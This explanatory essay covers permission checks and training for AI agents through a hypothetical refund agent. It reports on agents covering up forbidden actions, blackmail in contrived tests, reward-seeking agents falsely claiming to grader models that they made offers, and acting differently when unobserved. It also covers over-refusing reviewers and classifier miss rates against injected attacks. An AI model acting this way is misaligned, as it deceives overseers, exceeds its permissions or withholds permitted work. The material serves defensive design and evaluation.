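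If a model writes a new policy for each task, the policies can differ even when the task is the same. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that should make its output vary least. The policies' average similarity was only about 0.76, where 1 means identical. Two Birch customers with the same complaint could get different treatment, and nobody could correct the policy once for everyone.

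In CSAgent, a model drafts the policies before anyone uses the application, so that developers can review them. Each policy covers one function and one reason for using it, called an intent. If a user wants to clear out temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asks to delete a particular file, the request must name it and the system must not depend on it. While the agent works, a model matches the request to one of the listed intents, and code then lets the function run only if every condition in the policy for that function and intent is true at that moment.

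The refund function at Birch might have these policies:

| Intent | Conditions, besides the $400 limit |
|---|---|
| Return working goods | The customer has declined credit |
| Return faulty goods | The service desk has confirmed the fault |
| Claim for a lost parcel | The courier has confirmed the loss |

If the model classifies the coffee machine as working, code blocks the payment until the customer has declined credit. If the model mistakes the machine's noise for a fault, code still blocks the payment because the service desk hasn't confirmed the fault. Because each intent requires separate evidence, most misclassifications are harmless. A request that fits no intent, such as one about a gift card, goes to a person or back to the agent for a new plan.

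In three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked 99.36% of attacks on average, reduced task completion by 9.33% and added 6.83% to the running time. A version that wrote its policies while the agent worked, much as Conseca does, blocked 97.09%.

CSAgent's drawbacks were much greater than average on AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tasks often depend on emails and web pages. It added 48% to the running time, and the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed while under attack fell from 54% to 35%. Part of that drop occurred because the experimenters ended each task at its first refusal, whereas a real agent could ask the user or try something else.

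Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that CSAgent runs an action only if it meets the policy's conditions. They define such actions as safe, so the proof doesn't establish that the policy itself is right. Some of the generated policies were incomplete, and the gaps let some attacks through in two benchmarks. After a round of corrections, CSAgent blocked every attack in both, but this doesn't show how the corrected policies would handle new attacks.

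### A second model that judges each action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model, the classifier, to allow or block actions. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 professional testers did. By November 12, 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The agent doesn't need the classifier's approval to read files or edit them inside the project folder. Anthropic explains that the classifier checks most other actions in two passes. A quick first pass allows or flags each action, leaning towards caution, and a slower second pass reasons about the flagged actions.

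The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't, or the results of tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. But without them, it can't always determine where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels job 123, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

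#### Describing the site

Administrators describe their site in ordinary prose, and Anthropic advises them to write as if for a new engineer. The description can cover the company and its work, the repositories, internal domains and storage it trusts, and the systems and data it considers sensitive. At first, the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the servers already linked to that repository. It treats every unlisted destination as external, so sending data there counts as a possible leak. If a company forgets to list its own code server, the classifier blocks routine uploads to it.

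The classifier ignores trust settings stored in the repository, because otherwise settings in a downloaded repository could expand the agent's permissions by marking a stranger's server as trusted. It does read the project's instruction file for conventions, such as a ban on overwriting shared history.

The classifier's rules apply in four tiers. The last column suggests what each could contain if Birch built a similar check for refunds.

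| Tier | Effect | Example in Claude Code | Possible equivalent at Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Always blocks | Sending secrets outside the company | Sending customer records outside the company |
| Soft deny | Blocks unless an exception or explicit request applies | Overwriting a project's shared history | Refunding before offering credit |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | A routine operation that the company permits | Refunding recalled goods at once |
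| Explicit intent | Lifts the remaining soft denies | A user asks for exactly this overwrite | The finance manager orders this refund |

A general request doesn't count as explicit intent, so "Clean up the repository" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the repository's history. Because the classifier can make mistakes, Anthropic recommends that companies put absolute prohibitions in centrally managed rules that code checks before the classifier runs. Administrators can also use these rules to require a person's approval for particular commands.

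Based on the customer's complaint, a classifier for Birch could classify the machine as loud but not faulty and block the payment without waiting for the service desk. It could also classify the machine as faulty and allow the payment. Birch would have to change the design so that only messages from authorised staff count as explicit intent, because customers can't approve their own refunds. The agent would also have to make its credit offer through a tool, because the classifier doesn't receive the agent's messages as input.

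#### What it misses and what it blocks wrongly

In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from real work at Anthropic. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the commit history. A refund classifier could make the same mistake if a supervisor at Birch wrote "please sort this customer out" and it treated the message as approval for a refund.

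Even a low rate of wrong blocks can produce more wrong blocks than right ones. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them go too far, a classifier with these error rates blocks about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to try a different way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

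Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the environment, including whether a repository is public, the state of the user's files, and rules for handling data. The share of all the attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

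Anthropic had seen some of those attacks while making the changes, so the better evidence comes from a set that Apollo withheld. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate there also started at 12%, the new rate would be about 8%. The attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in normal use may be higher or lower.

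The improvement supports the view that checks need knowledge of the site. Uploading code to a private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public one could be a leak, and the command alone may not show whether the repository is public. However, the test doesn't isolate the value of this knowledge, because the data rules are closer to policy than to facts about the site. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

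#### Models that judge refunds and other permissions

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested model reviewers on work closer to Birch's. They placed each of 50 operations in four situations, two where it was allowed and two where it was forbidden. For example, a refund might be allowed while a manager's delegation is active but not after the manager withdraws it. A reviewer therefore can't score well by always allowing refunds or always blocking them.

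Two of the eight reviewers made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. A refund issued without permission contains no harmful content, so a general safety filter can't replace a permission check.

Some of the blocks were failed reviews. When Qwen3.5-9B had to set out its findings in a fixed format, the program blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the program couldn't read the model's answer and blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 allowed operations went through. Forcing the model to produce a readable format raised the number of allowed operations that went through to 71, and the program still blocked every forbidden operation in that run. An operator should therefore count unreadable answers separately from refusals.

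Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. When Jing and colleagues also required approval from another model, that model blocked the wrong approval but rejected 171 requests that the rules allowed. If each of those became a $6 referral, preventing one wrong approval would cost $1,026. That expense would be justified to protect a customer database, but not to prevent a mistaken $400 refund.

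### Making sure that a required approval happens

An agent can recognise a risk and still not ask for the approval that the policy requires. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) had two small models process 166 fictional but realistic new employees and choose standard checks, enhanced checks or human approval for each. The policy required human approval for the 43 who had access to sensitive data and were either managers or contractors.

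Qwen2.5 flagged all 43 cases that needed a person's approval as risky, but it chose enhanced checks for them, which was one level too low. It was still 74% accurate overall on whether a case needed approval, because most new employees didn't need it. Llama 3.1 erred in the other direction, sending all 43 cases to a person along with ten that didn't need approval.

Neither model had seen the policy, so it isn't surprising that they put the threshold in the wrong place. The experiment is more useful as a demonstration of the remedy. Code works out the minimum level from the employee's record and compares it with the model's choice:

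level applied = the stricter of (model's choice, policy's minimum)

With this minimum in place, all 43 cases went to a person, whichever model made the choice. If several rules apply, the code uses the strictest minimum. Birch could do the same with the levels "pay", "pay and review later" and "ask the finance manager". For a $450 refund, the minimum would be "ask the finance manager", however confident the agent was that it should pay.

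The floor can't prevent unnecessary referrals, because it only makes decisions stricter. Even with the floor, Llama 3.1 sent eight cases to a person unnecessarily. Since code can fully determine who needs approval here, the model adds nothing to that part of the decision. Pacella and colleagues concede this, but point out that companies are handing such decisions to agents anyway.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's agent CUGA attaches approval requirements to tools. After the agent writes the code for its next step, the system scans that code for tools on a sensitive list. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person confirms, so the agent doesn't have to realise that the step is risky.

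CUGA's full set of policies raised the success rate of one open model from 49% to 82% on 26 office tasks. This is weak evidence about the effect of approvals, because the gains that Shlomov and colleagues explain came from other policies, such as warnings about unreliable tools. Even when an approval step is guaranteed, the reviewer may not be careful.

### What code can decide and what needs judgment

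In the three benchmarks that Hong and colleagues analysed, code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. For example, code can stop an airline's agent from cancelling a flight that the customer has already taken. Code could probably enforce a smaller share at a site like Cedar, because these three benchmarks had precise written rules. Of the 80 benchmarks in their wider review, 85% had either no such rules or only vague goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe".

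Most of the refund agent's permissions have a part for code and a part for judgment.

| Requirement | What code can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the limits | The amount and the quarterly total | Whether two claims are really one |
| Pay only the account holder | Whether the person has logged in | Whether a caller is who they claim to be |
| Offer credit first | Whether a tool recorded the offer and the answer | Whether "I suppose so" means yes |
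| Never offer credit for faulty goods | Whether the service desk recorded a fault | Whether a loud machine is faulty |
| Telephone Cedar's large customers | Whether the account manager marked the customer as large | Which customers deserve the mark |

A company can often make the judgment once, store the result in a record, and have code use it from then on. This works well for Cedar's large customers, who change slowly, and less well for complaints, which are all different. For complaints, a model could propose an answer for the service desk to confirm, at least when the refund is large enough to justify the time.

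Running the code checks first makes sense because they are fast and give the same result every time. A model can then judge the cases that the code allows but can't fully assess. If the model is only allowed to add restrictions, its mistakes can inconvenience customers but can't override a limit. The operator still has to watch how often the model refuses valid requests, as the 171 rejections show.

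### When the description of the site is wrong or old

Every check depends on a description of the site, such as a number in a program or a paragraph about trusted servers. If Birch raises its limit to $500 but the program still uses $400, the agent can't pay a valid $450 claim, and somebody complains. If Birch lowers the limit to $300 instead, the agent refunds $350 for the coffee machine and nobody notices. Complaints therefore tend to lead to corrections when a description is too strict, but not when it is too loose.

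For Claude Code, Anthropic advises that repeated blocks for the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks context, and that the administrator should add the destination to the description. There is no similar warning when a listed destination no longer deserves trust. If a company gives an outside partner access to a listed storage area, the classifier will keep treating the area as internal until someone changes the entry. Each entry should therefore have a person responsible for checking it at fixed intervals.

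Claude Code can also draft the description, based partly on the servers and storage that appear in the agent's recent commands. This saves work, but the draft may include places where the agent shouldn't be sending data. The user accepts or rejects the draft as a whole, so each entry is worth checking afterwards. A company that writes its own list of rules should explicitly include the built-in ones, because a custom list otherwise replaces them.

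The mechanisms adopt a changed limit in different ways. With fixed rules, the new limit applies from the next request. Conseca applies it from the next task, provided someone has updated the trusted information. CSAgent's developers can revise its policies when an application changes. CSAgent also logs cases where users wanted an action that it had refused. Developers can use these logs to find missing policies, but they should review the cases before accepting a suggested change, since users may have approved some out of habit.

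An error in the underlying records is harder to catch, because the check can work as designed. In the process that Pacella and colleagues studied, a contractor wrongly recorded as a permanent employee could get access to sensitive data without human approval. The log would show that the case had met the policy's minimum.

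## Training an agent to respect permissions that change with context

A check in code can stop the refund agent from overpaying, but an agent that repeatedly attempts refunds that the check blocks wastes customers' time. Code also can't determine whether "I suppose so" means that a customer has accepted credit. A company that tunes its own model may therefore want to train it to respect permissions, in addition to using checks in code.

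The agent has to learn to find whichever permission is in force, use it fully, and ask when a case falls outside it or the policy gives no answer. At Alder, where the limit is $500, the agent should pay a valid $480 claim without asking. If the supervisor lowers the limit to $300 tomorrow, the agent should refer the same claim without any new training.

### How one site's rules come to look universal

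If the company trains the agent only on Alder's past cases, the agent might learn to pay valid claims of up to $500, or it might learn to pay valid claims up to whatever limit the policy states. Both rules give the same answer in every Alder case, so training rewards them equally. But at Birch, where the limit is $400, an agent that learned the first rule would pay a $450 claim that it should have referred.

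When the training cases fit several rules, earlier training can determine which one the model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of how a model should behave. After identical fine-tuning, models trained on different specifications could adopt different values. Documents explaining that each site sets its own limits might similarly encourage an agent to look up the limit, though the experiment was about values rather than site rules.

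Training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a very simple simulated learner whose reward ignored one trait of its actions. The trait still became more common when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, closely predicted these changes from how the trait and the reward varied together. At Alder, an agent that never mentions credit finishes sooner and loses nothing, so training there could strengthen a habit that breaks Birch's rule.

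### Pairs of cases that differ only in the policy

The company can break the link between such a habit and the reward by building training cases in pairs that have the same request, order record and tools but differ in one line of the site's policy. Suppose a customer returns a working blender that cost $300. The agent should pay if the line is Alder's, "No condition before paying", and offer credit if it is Birch's, "Offer credit before paying". In a third version, the line is blank and the agent should ask the finance manager.

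An agent that ignores the policy can't get all three right, but an agent might still learn a shortcut. If the credit rule always appears with Birch's name, the agent can learn to respond to the name instead of the rule. Some cases should therefore put Birch's rule at a site called Alder, or at an invented company. The wording and position of the rule should vary too, and the blank policies shouldn't all be shorter than the others.

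Other pairs should change an irrelevant detail, such as how politely the customer asks, but keep the right action the same, so that the agent learns to ignore such details. In a few cases the policy should change partway through, for example when a supervisor withdraws a permission after the agent has looked up the order.

The starting model also has to try each kind of action at least occasionally. In the simulation of hitchhiking traits, a trait could not spread if no action displayed it, however strongly it would have correlated with the reward. If the model never asks, the company can first train it on written examples that include asking.

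Those examples can pass on unwanted habits from the model that wrote them. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced two odd behaviors of a Gemini model, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviors, but dropping the prompts did not. If the model that writes Birch's examples tends to give in to customers, deleting the transcripts in which it visibly does so may not be enough.

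#### Holding out whole sites

The company should reserve some sites for testing and keep everything from them out of training, including their documents, tool names and policies. If it reserves only individual tasks, the agent can pass the test by remembering rules it learned from other tasks at the same site. The company should also reserve at least one kind of rule for testing, because an agent that has seen forty different refund limits may handle a new one well but fail the first time a policy requires a telephone call.

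The number of held-out sites limits the test's precision. If success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across sites (the low end of the range for the phone apps), the average over ten sites has a standard error of about 6.3 points, no matter how many tasks the agent attempts at each. With fifty sites, the standard error falls to about 2.8 points.

Three subsidiaries are too few for training, so most of the sites would have to be invented. A policy with six lines and three possible settings each gives 729 combinations, but they all contain the same six kinds of rule. The test still needs real sites, because people who invent policies tend to write them more clearly than a real company does.

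### Setting the rewards

The rewards need separate penalties for overstepping a permission and for asking for one the agent already has. This table gives possible rewards for the blender.

| Policy before paying | Pay at once | Offer credit | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 1 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Offer credit | -4 | 1 | -0.5 |
| Blank | -4 | -1 | 1 |

The point differences within each row are based on invented costs, with each point worth $4. A needless question scores 1.5 points less than the right action because a referral costs $6. Paying without the required offer of credit scores five points less, or $20, which would be the average loss if one customer in five would have accepted credit and each acceptance saved the company $100.

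If the three versions are equally common, an agent that always pays averages -2.33 points and one that always offers credit averages -0.33. An agent that always asks averages 0, and one that follows the policy averages 1.

Early in training, the agent will follow the policy only some of the time. If it reads the policy correctly in 80% of cases and simply pays in the rest, it averages 0.33. This is better than always asking, so training should move it towards reading the policy more reliably.

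Now suppose the finance manager, worried about improper payments, raises the penalty for them from 4 points to 20. The same agent's average falls to -1.8, while always asking still averages 0. For an agent that reads the policy correctly with probability r and pays otherwise, following the policy beats always asking only if

r > (V - 0.5) / (V + 1)

where V is the penalty for an improper payment. At 4 points, the agent has to read the policy correctly at least 70% of the time. At 20 points it needs 93%, and until it gets there, training favors asking about everything.

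Reading permissions perfectly would still score highest, but the agent may never learn to do it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, reinforces the attempts at a task that score above the average for that task. Once the agent asks on every attempt, all the attempts score the same, so there is nothing to reinforce. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar rich-get-richer effect, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to explore first.

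An unbalanced set of cases can cause the same problem. If 80% of the training policies are blank, an agent that always asks averages 0.7 points even with the original penalties.

The company can start with a moderate penalty and raise it once the agent reads policies well. To prevent rare but severe mistakes, the company can block them in code instead of adding a huge penalty to the training. It should also report overstepping and needless asking separately, because an agent that always asks never oversteps, and its problem shows up only in the rate of needless questions.

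### Training on disclosure and access

Permission to share information, like permission to pay, often depends on the setting. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, one at a time, by searching the literature and then proposing methods and training data. One was violating people's privacy. For this, Claude used three public benchmarks, ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench and PrivacyLens, which test whether a model shares information only when the context makes it appropriate. Training improved the models' performance on the benchmarks without degrading their capabilities.

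This result suggests that developers can train context-dependent disclosure. But Claude's goal was to raise scores on these benchmarks, so the gains don't show how the models would behave in a new company. Privacy tests also draw largely on laws and expectations that many people share. A model may have learned in earlier training that a doctor shouldn't send a patient's results to an employer, but it has no such background for Birch's credit offer.

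Some access control doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Anthropic has studied a way to confine a language model's potentially harmful knowledge to particular modules, which an operator can switch on or off. A hospital might one day use something similar to give different departments different versions of one model. But it wouldn't help with the blender refund, because the agent needs to know how to issue refunds at every site.

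Strong general-purpose models may need little special training to recognize a permission, since two of the eight model reviewers in the earlier test made no mistakes. But judging someone else's action may be easier than respecting a limit while a customer is pressing for money.

### What training in one simulated company can show

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a setting much like the refund agent's. Corecraft is a simulated online seller of computer parts with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, warranties and company policies. The agent does customer support with 23 tools. Some tasks require it to apply business rules, for example, to decide whether a customer qualifies for a refund given the purchase date and the product's condition.

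The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model from China, on 1,000 tasks using GRPO, with 16 attempts at each. They kept another 150 tasks for testing. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of test tasks on which the model met every requirement rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, a gain of about 17 tasks. It then scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and about the same as GPT-5.1 (36.86%), both of which are now old.

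Results on the 150 test tasks are weak evidence of how the model would perform at other companies, because the researchers split Corecraft's tasks at random between training and testing. Both sets therefore involved the same company, tools and policies. A model that had memorized Corecraft's return window would do better on this test but worse at a shop with a different window.

Mehta and colleagues also tested the model on other benchmarks, where its scores rose too.

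| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool calls (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Several tool calls at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service at another simulated shop (τ²-Bench Retail) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The other shop is the closest thing here to a new company, so the gain of 7.4 points there is evidence that some of the skill carries over. The model also became more reliable on Toolathlon, where the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108. These gains are larger than most from the simpler training environments discussed earlier.

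The trained model may have carried over general competence rather than respect for a new site's policy. In Mehta and colleagues' examples, it compares dates explicitly, applies a 30-day window correctly, and takes steps in a sensible order, all of which are useful in any shop. The researchers could test whether it also reads the new shop's rules by changing only those rules and checking whether its actions change with them.

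The researchers credit the realistic environment, varied tasks and expert grading for the transfer, but they did not train a comparison model on a simplified version of Corecraft. The earlier results with Sokoban and AlfWorld give some reason to doubt that realism matters.

Corecraft's reward has a further weakness for permission training. Each attempt's score was the share of requirements it met, so an agent that missed only the credit offer out of ten requirements would still score 0.9. A language model also graded the agent's final response, in which the agent might falsely claim to have offered credit. A company training a refund agent should check the payment and offer records directly and penalize serious breaches separately.

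### Whether good conduct carries over

Training might carry over better if it taught the reasons for respecting a site's authority along with the rules. The best evidence comes from research on ethical conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They fine-tuned the model on different examples and measured how often it still misbehaved.

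| Additional training | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice examples are surprising because they were ordinary conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools, and because they contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%.

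Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in a broad audit. Explanations had also helped GPT-4o learn when to make exceptions, but had not helped Gemini.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a change that resembles the paired design. They kept harmful requests the same but varied the model's standing instructions and added tools it never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. However, refusing was presumably right in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to switch its action when the policy changes.

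Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing seven months later about another Anthropic team's work, Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also describes cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic has used its newer training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods probably did not prevent the more recent cases involving Claude.

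The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases close to the test generalized poorly, and they don't claim that their better methods work everywhere. Their tests covered a limited set of situations, mostly with small and medium-sized models.

The paired cases for a refund agent are closer to the kind of training that failed to carry over. An agent could master hundreds of credit and limit rules without learning anything about a policy on customer data. Each example should therefore explain why the site's policy decides the case: "Birch's finance manager sets the refund conditions here, and this policy requires an offer of credit." The company training the agent could also include conversations in which an employee asks how to handle an unclear permission, as its version of the advice examples.

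It's uncertain how well this would work, because the ethical principles in Kutasov's research apply everywhere, whereas a permission can require opposite actions at two sites. The agent might learn the principle that each site sets its own limits and apply it at new sites, even though the limits themselves don't carry over. That would have to be tested at sites the agent has never seen.

### How varied training can favor reward-seeking

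Adding more sites and more kinds of rule is the obvious response to narrow training, but it may also encourage reward-seeking, in which the agent works out what the grader will score highly and does that, whether or not it is what the operator wants.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

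Suppose the company can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place at Birch, a habit that works only at Birch can be rewarded 10,000 times. If the company spreads them evenly over 100 sites, including Birch, that habit can be rewarded only 100 times, while a strategy that works at every site can still be rewarded 10,000 times.

Reading the policy in force also works at every site, so variety should strengthen the behavior the company wants. If the grader always scores according to the policy, an agent that respects the policy and one that seeks reward earn the same reward, so training can't favor either. Their rewards differ only where the grader makes mistakes. For example, if the grader believes whatever the agent reports, a reward-seeking agent may learn to say it offered credit when it didn't. More sites mean more graders, or more policies for the same grader to apply, so there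 are more chances for such mistakes.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking multiplies the variety needed for it to dominate by about the same factor. A company can't use a toy model to determine whether forty sites are too many.

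Experiments on real models have given mixed results about reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find this effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it. Neither experiment directly tests the prediction about variety, because both compared earlier and later stages of training rather than more and less varied training.

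The prediction is a reason to check the grader before adding more sites, for example by having people grade a sample of attempts from each site. It doesn't justify training on a single site, which would almost certainly teach the agent that site's rules.

The company can also test for reward-seeking with another kind of pair. Both cases have the same request and policy, but in one the agent reads that the grader will look only at customer satisfaction. An agent that respects Birch's policy offers credit in both cases. If the agent skips the offer when it believes nobody will check, the company has probably trained it to please the grader.

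## Testing an agent at a site, widening its permission and withdrawing it

An agent that follows the credit rule at forty invented shops may still break it at Birch, where real customers change their minds and the records have gaps. The operator can test this without much risk by letting the agent do a little more at each stage and deciding beforehand which results would let it continue.

### Five stages

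| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | What must be true to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Decides past requests in a test copy of the software | Judge each difference from what staff decided | No serious errors, and an explanation for every repeated one |
| 2. Shadow | Decides live requests, with no effect | Handle the requests as usual, then compare | No new local rules have come to light for several weeks |
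| 3. Approval first | Talks to customers and proposes each action | Approve or reject every action | Error rate below a set limit, and reviewers catch the test cases |
| 4. Review afterwards | Acts alone | Check every case, preferably within a day | Error rate still below the limit on new cases, and no severe harm |
| 5. Sampling | Acts alone | Check a random sample and all cases of certain kinds | |

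Replay takes little effort because the company already has the requests and the decisions. The test copy has to show each order as it stood on the day of the request, or the agent will find the refund already recorded. Some old decisions will be wrong or will follow a limit that has since changed, so a person has to judge each difference between the agent's decision and the original. Replay also misses whatever staff didn't record. If Cedar's staff telephoned a large customer but entered only "refused", a polite refusal by email from the agent will appear to match what they did.

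The shadow stage adds current customers and records. Staff should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, since otherwise they may follow it. When their decision differs from the agent's, it helps to ask what they knew that the agent didn't.

Customers don't respond to the agent in either of these stages, so the third stage is the first to test how it handles a customer who pleads for an exception or corrects a date halfway through the conversation. Many of the support agents described earlier failed in these situations.

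Different actions can be at different stages. At Alder, the agent might refund up to $100 under sampling while a person still approves anything larger. Actions that the company can't undo should stay at the third stage.

The operator should also decide in advance what moves the agent back to an earlier stage, because after a failure someone will usually have a reason to call it a one-off. At Birch, if the agent made a payment outside its permission or caused any severe harm, the operator could go back to requiring approval before each action of that kind, starting the same day. More than an agreed number of minor errors could move that kind of action back one stage. Any member of staff might be allowed to order a move back, but a move up needs the finance manager's signature.

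### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails at a true rate p, the chance that it handles n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly

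p = 3/n

| To show a failure rate below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A company that tests an agent separately at ten sites needs 2,990 error-free cases, or 299 per site, to show that the error rate is below 1% at each. At $6 a review, that costs $17,940.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. One with a true failure rate of 0.5% gets through 299 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. The operator can choose a longer test that allows one failure, since one failure in 473 cases also shows a rate below 1%, but must make that choice before seeing the results. If the operator corrects the agent after a failure, the count starts again with new requests, because passing the old ones would show only that the correction works on them.

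The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose 300 requests come in 30 groups of ten, such as complaints about the same faulty product, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. A clean record then counts as only 30 independent cases and gives a bound of about 10%.

The record is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss errors. If they catch a share d of the agent's mistakes, the bound on its failure rate rises to about 3/(n × d). With the 75% catch rate from the earlier Birch example, 299 apparently clean cases show a failure rate below about 1.3%.

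### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses staged permission for AI that prescribes medicine. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office must act together with the agency that regulates the industry.

The newest program started in October 2026 and lets an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill out a questionnaire and scan their faces with the app. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app can then choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and that the program covers adults without severe acne. Two earlier pilots, by Doctronic and Legion, cover only prescription renewals.

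| | Nolla | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| After that | Sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month |
| Condition for moving up | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, the state's written approval | Consistent safety | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |

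The Doctronic numbers come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and the Legion numbers come from a summary by the same department. Nolla's conditions appear in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which also reports that two physicians must independently approve each of the early prescriptions and that the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

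Published accounts differ on how often physicians review Nolla's later cases. For the second stage, ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews, while ABC News reports reviews at least weekly. If that stage's 400 patients arrive evenly over eight weeks, the app could repeat a mistake on about 50 patients before anyone saw it under weekly review, compared with about seven under daily review. For the third stage, ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample, while ABC News describes a 10% sample each month plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

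#### What Nolla's numbers could show

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 patients, the error rate would probably be below 3%. With no errors in 500 patients, it would probably be below 0.6%. But Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with just over 96% of its system's recommendations so far. At a 96% rate, the chance of 100 agreements in a row is under 2%, so a perfect record is unlikely even if the app works as well as the company says.

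The actual condition is much easier to meet. The app can reach 95% agreement with five disagreements in 100 patients, which rules out only disagreement rates above about 10%. If physicians disagreed with the app 8% of the time, it would still have an 18% chance of passing. Requiring no serious adverse events is also a weak test with 100 patients. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no such case in the first 100.

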